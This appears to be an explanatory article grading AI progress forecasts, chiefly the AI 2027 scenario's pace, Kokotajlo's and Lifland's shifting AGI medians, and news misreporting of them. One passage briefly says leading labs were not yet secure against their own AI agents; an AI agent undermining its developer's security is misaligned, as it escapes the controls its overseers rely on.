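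The success rate of one in five is probably low partly because the site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, and gives no credit for being nearly right. Musk's prediction clearly failed, but Altman's is harder to judge. By September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year, so agents had begun to do paid work, though few companies used them in the way he seemed to imply.

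Anthropic's forecast that AI systems will match Nobel Prize winners by early 2027 comes due very soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6 percent. It gave the company some credit for naming a date, but called for a more precise definition and some intermediate predictions. Without them, outsiders could learn little until the deadline, and then might disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

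Todd's rule may not work for AGI either. Applying it to Amodei's January 2025 forecast of 2026 or 2027 gives anything from 2026 to the early 2030s. Nobody has tested whether delays grow in proportion over several years, and the rule is based on advances much smaller than AGI.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) makes an unusually large number of checkable predictions, including figures for benchmarks, revenue and compute. In the scenario, published on 3 April 2025, AI fully automates coding and then develops into superintelligence during 2027.

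The group grades the scenario by pace. If a development was due ten months after publication but took twenty, it happened at 50 percent of the predicted pace. In February 2026 *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* put the overall pace at about 65 percent. The group averaged by category so that a subject with many predictions didn't dominate the result. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 percent. By July, new data had raised the overall figure to about 75 percent.

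Some of the 2025 results varied widely:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Compute grew roughly as the scenario had described, though the group doubted that any company had trained a model with much more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The descriptions of AI agents were also fairly accurate. Personal assistants that could order food or book a trip arrived but struggled to find users, while coding agents spread quickly among programmers.

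The time-horizon prediction is hard to grade because the group had published a faulty graph. Real progress ran at 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, but at only 66 percent of the pace on the published graph. Naam compares the original scenario with research tasks inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the scenario's time horizons at 80 percent success were more than 110 times too long. The faulty graph may account for some of this error. Most of the rest comes from the wider gap between benchmarks and real work, which Naam also found without using the scenario.

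In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the world was moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario. By then they had dropped the oldest predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, which probably raised the figure. But they still counted public concern about AI, their worst prediction, even though it has no direct effect on how fast the technology improves. They calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if the pace stayed at 75 percent, or in early 2028 if it stayed at 60 percent.

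Progress was slower than in *AI 2027*, which is roughly what its lead author, Kokotajlo, should have expected, because the scenario followed the most likely path and his median date for AGI was later. If AGI arrives about 30 months after publication in the scenario and his median was mid-2028, about 39 months after publication, his median implied about 77 percent of the scenario's pace.

The scenario's forecast was most clearly too low for revenue. In it, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

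Its chapter on mid-2026 also did badly on Chinese government policy. It predicted that the government would have merged the country's AI projects and made computing power for them a high priority. Lifland and colleagues thought they would probably have heard if this had happened. The scenario's technical predictions fared better. It put China about six months behind, with 12 percent of the world's AI compute, and both figures still seemed reasonable in August.

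The scenario also expected the leading American company to be secure against criminal hackers and disloyal employees by then. Lifland and colleagues judged that OpenAI and Anthropic had not reached that level, because they weren't yet secure against their own AI agents. The companies may do better at the narrower task of protecting model weights from theft.

In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The world took 19 months to reach a level that the scenario reached after 24, which would be about 126 percent of the scenario's pace. In August, the same group had found that this measure was the furthest behind the scenario.

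Such a fast reversal is possible, but the new figure depends on METR's uncertain guess about AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration. If AI's contribution was near the bottom of the plausible range, research was probably still behind the scenario. The calculation also covers only one quantity at one company, so it doesn't show that the whole scenario is five months late, and it leaves the August estimate for everything else largely unchanged.

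### Kokotajlo's changing median

Daniel Kokotajlo first became known for forecasting through his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like". The blog Astral Codex Ten praised how much of it came true but noted some errors. Kokotajlo expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

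His AGI forecasts have changed a great deal. The table compares them with Eli Lifland's, using the AI Futures Project's history and the changes announced in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
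| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The early entries are rough. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40 percent. The group later estimated the medians these might imply. The November 2020 figure was for the point after which people could no longer change the outcome, which may not be when AGI arrives.

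Lifland moved his AGI forecast from 2060 to 2031 in about four years. At first he distrusted early dates because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to go into AI safety. In 2022, he found that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. He made later revisions because of new models of AI progress and higher-than-expected scores on research tasks.

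Kokotajlo moved his median forecast to 2027 much sooner and kept it there for over two years. In December 2022 his median was about four and a half years away, and in January 2026 it was almost five years away. AGI was therefore no closer by his forecast after three years, as critics who say AGI is always described as imminent would have predicted. By November 2026 his median was only about a year away.

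These swings show how wide the uncertainty around a single median should be. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and soon moved most of the way back. Neither forecaster was necessarily careless, since they gave reasons for the changes and sometimes corrected their models.

### What the newspapers got wrong

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Irish Examiner reprinted the story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast from 2028 to the end of 2030, but several reports made the change look much bigger.

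In January, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder was late 2029. TechCentral.ie wrote that his group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034. This exaggerated the delay, because it compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of a new one. The early 2030s date matched the forecast of Lifland, whose inputs the group's website displayed by default. Several newspapers mistook Lifland's forecast for Kokotajlo's.

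The 2034 date also refers to superintelligence, a later milestone than AGI. Comparing it with an older forecast of AGI in 2027 or 2028 counts the time between the two milestones as a delay. Lifland is again a likelier source for the date than Kokotajlo, because Lifland's median of early 2032 for the Automated Coder, plus the two years he expected between that and superintelligence, gives early 2034.

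Other articles implied that the group had been confident of 2027, although it had stressed its uncertainty. The group contacted the newspapers, but only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article. Three months after the headlines, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates earlier again.

### Impressive models and a mostly unchanged economy

Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but become useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. This fits part of the record. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, and the AI Digest's respondents expected more public concern than there was.

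Revenue is an exception to this pattern. Customers pay for AI because they find it useful, and even people who expected AGI soon underestimated how much they would pay. Not everyone underestimated benchmark results, either. The AI Digest's respondents came close on most of the benchmarks they forecast.

The size of the economy explains much of the apparent contradiction. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $105 billion in August was about a third of one percent of the American economy. That revenue could grow several times over in a year, surprising everyone who forecast it, and still barely appear in national statistics. The small economic effects so far are therefore a poor reason to expect AI's usefulness to grow slowly. A forecaster who gets next year's revenue right may still not know when AI will be able to replace most professionals.

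### Why good scores haven't settled the argument

In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with longer timelines did slightly better, by a margin that could be chance. People with short timelines might have been expected to do better, after two years in which AI progress beat most predictions.

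Five benchmarks over one year are a weak test, and 2026 might have favoured the bolder group. People who agree about next year's scores can also disagree completely about what the scores mean, and benchmark results can't settle that disagreement. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about how closely benchmarks track progress towards AGI.

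A result helps you decide between two forecasters only if they gave it different probabilities. Suppose you think Lifland and Erdil are equally likely to be right, and both gave a 60 percent chance that AI would score above 90 percent on FrontierMath. If it did, you would learn nothing about which of them to believe. If one had given it 60 percent and the other 20 percent, the first would now be three times as likely to be right as the second.

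It would be better to test forecasts on what benchmarks leave out, such as how much AI speeds up research inside a company, or whether it can take over long projects in law or medicine. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google support longer timelines, because they suggest that AI handles much shorter tasks at work than in tests. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace supports shorter ones. Kokotajlo's August model gave an acceleration that large less than a 4 percent chance, so his forecast missed too. But if someone with a longer timeline would have given it 1 percent, the result still favours Kokotajlo by up to four to one, provided METR's estimate is right.
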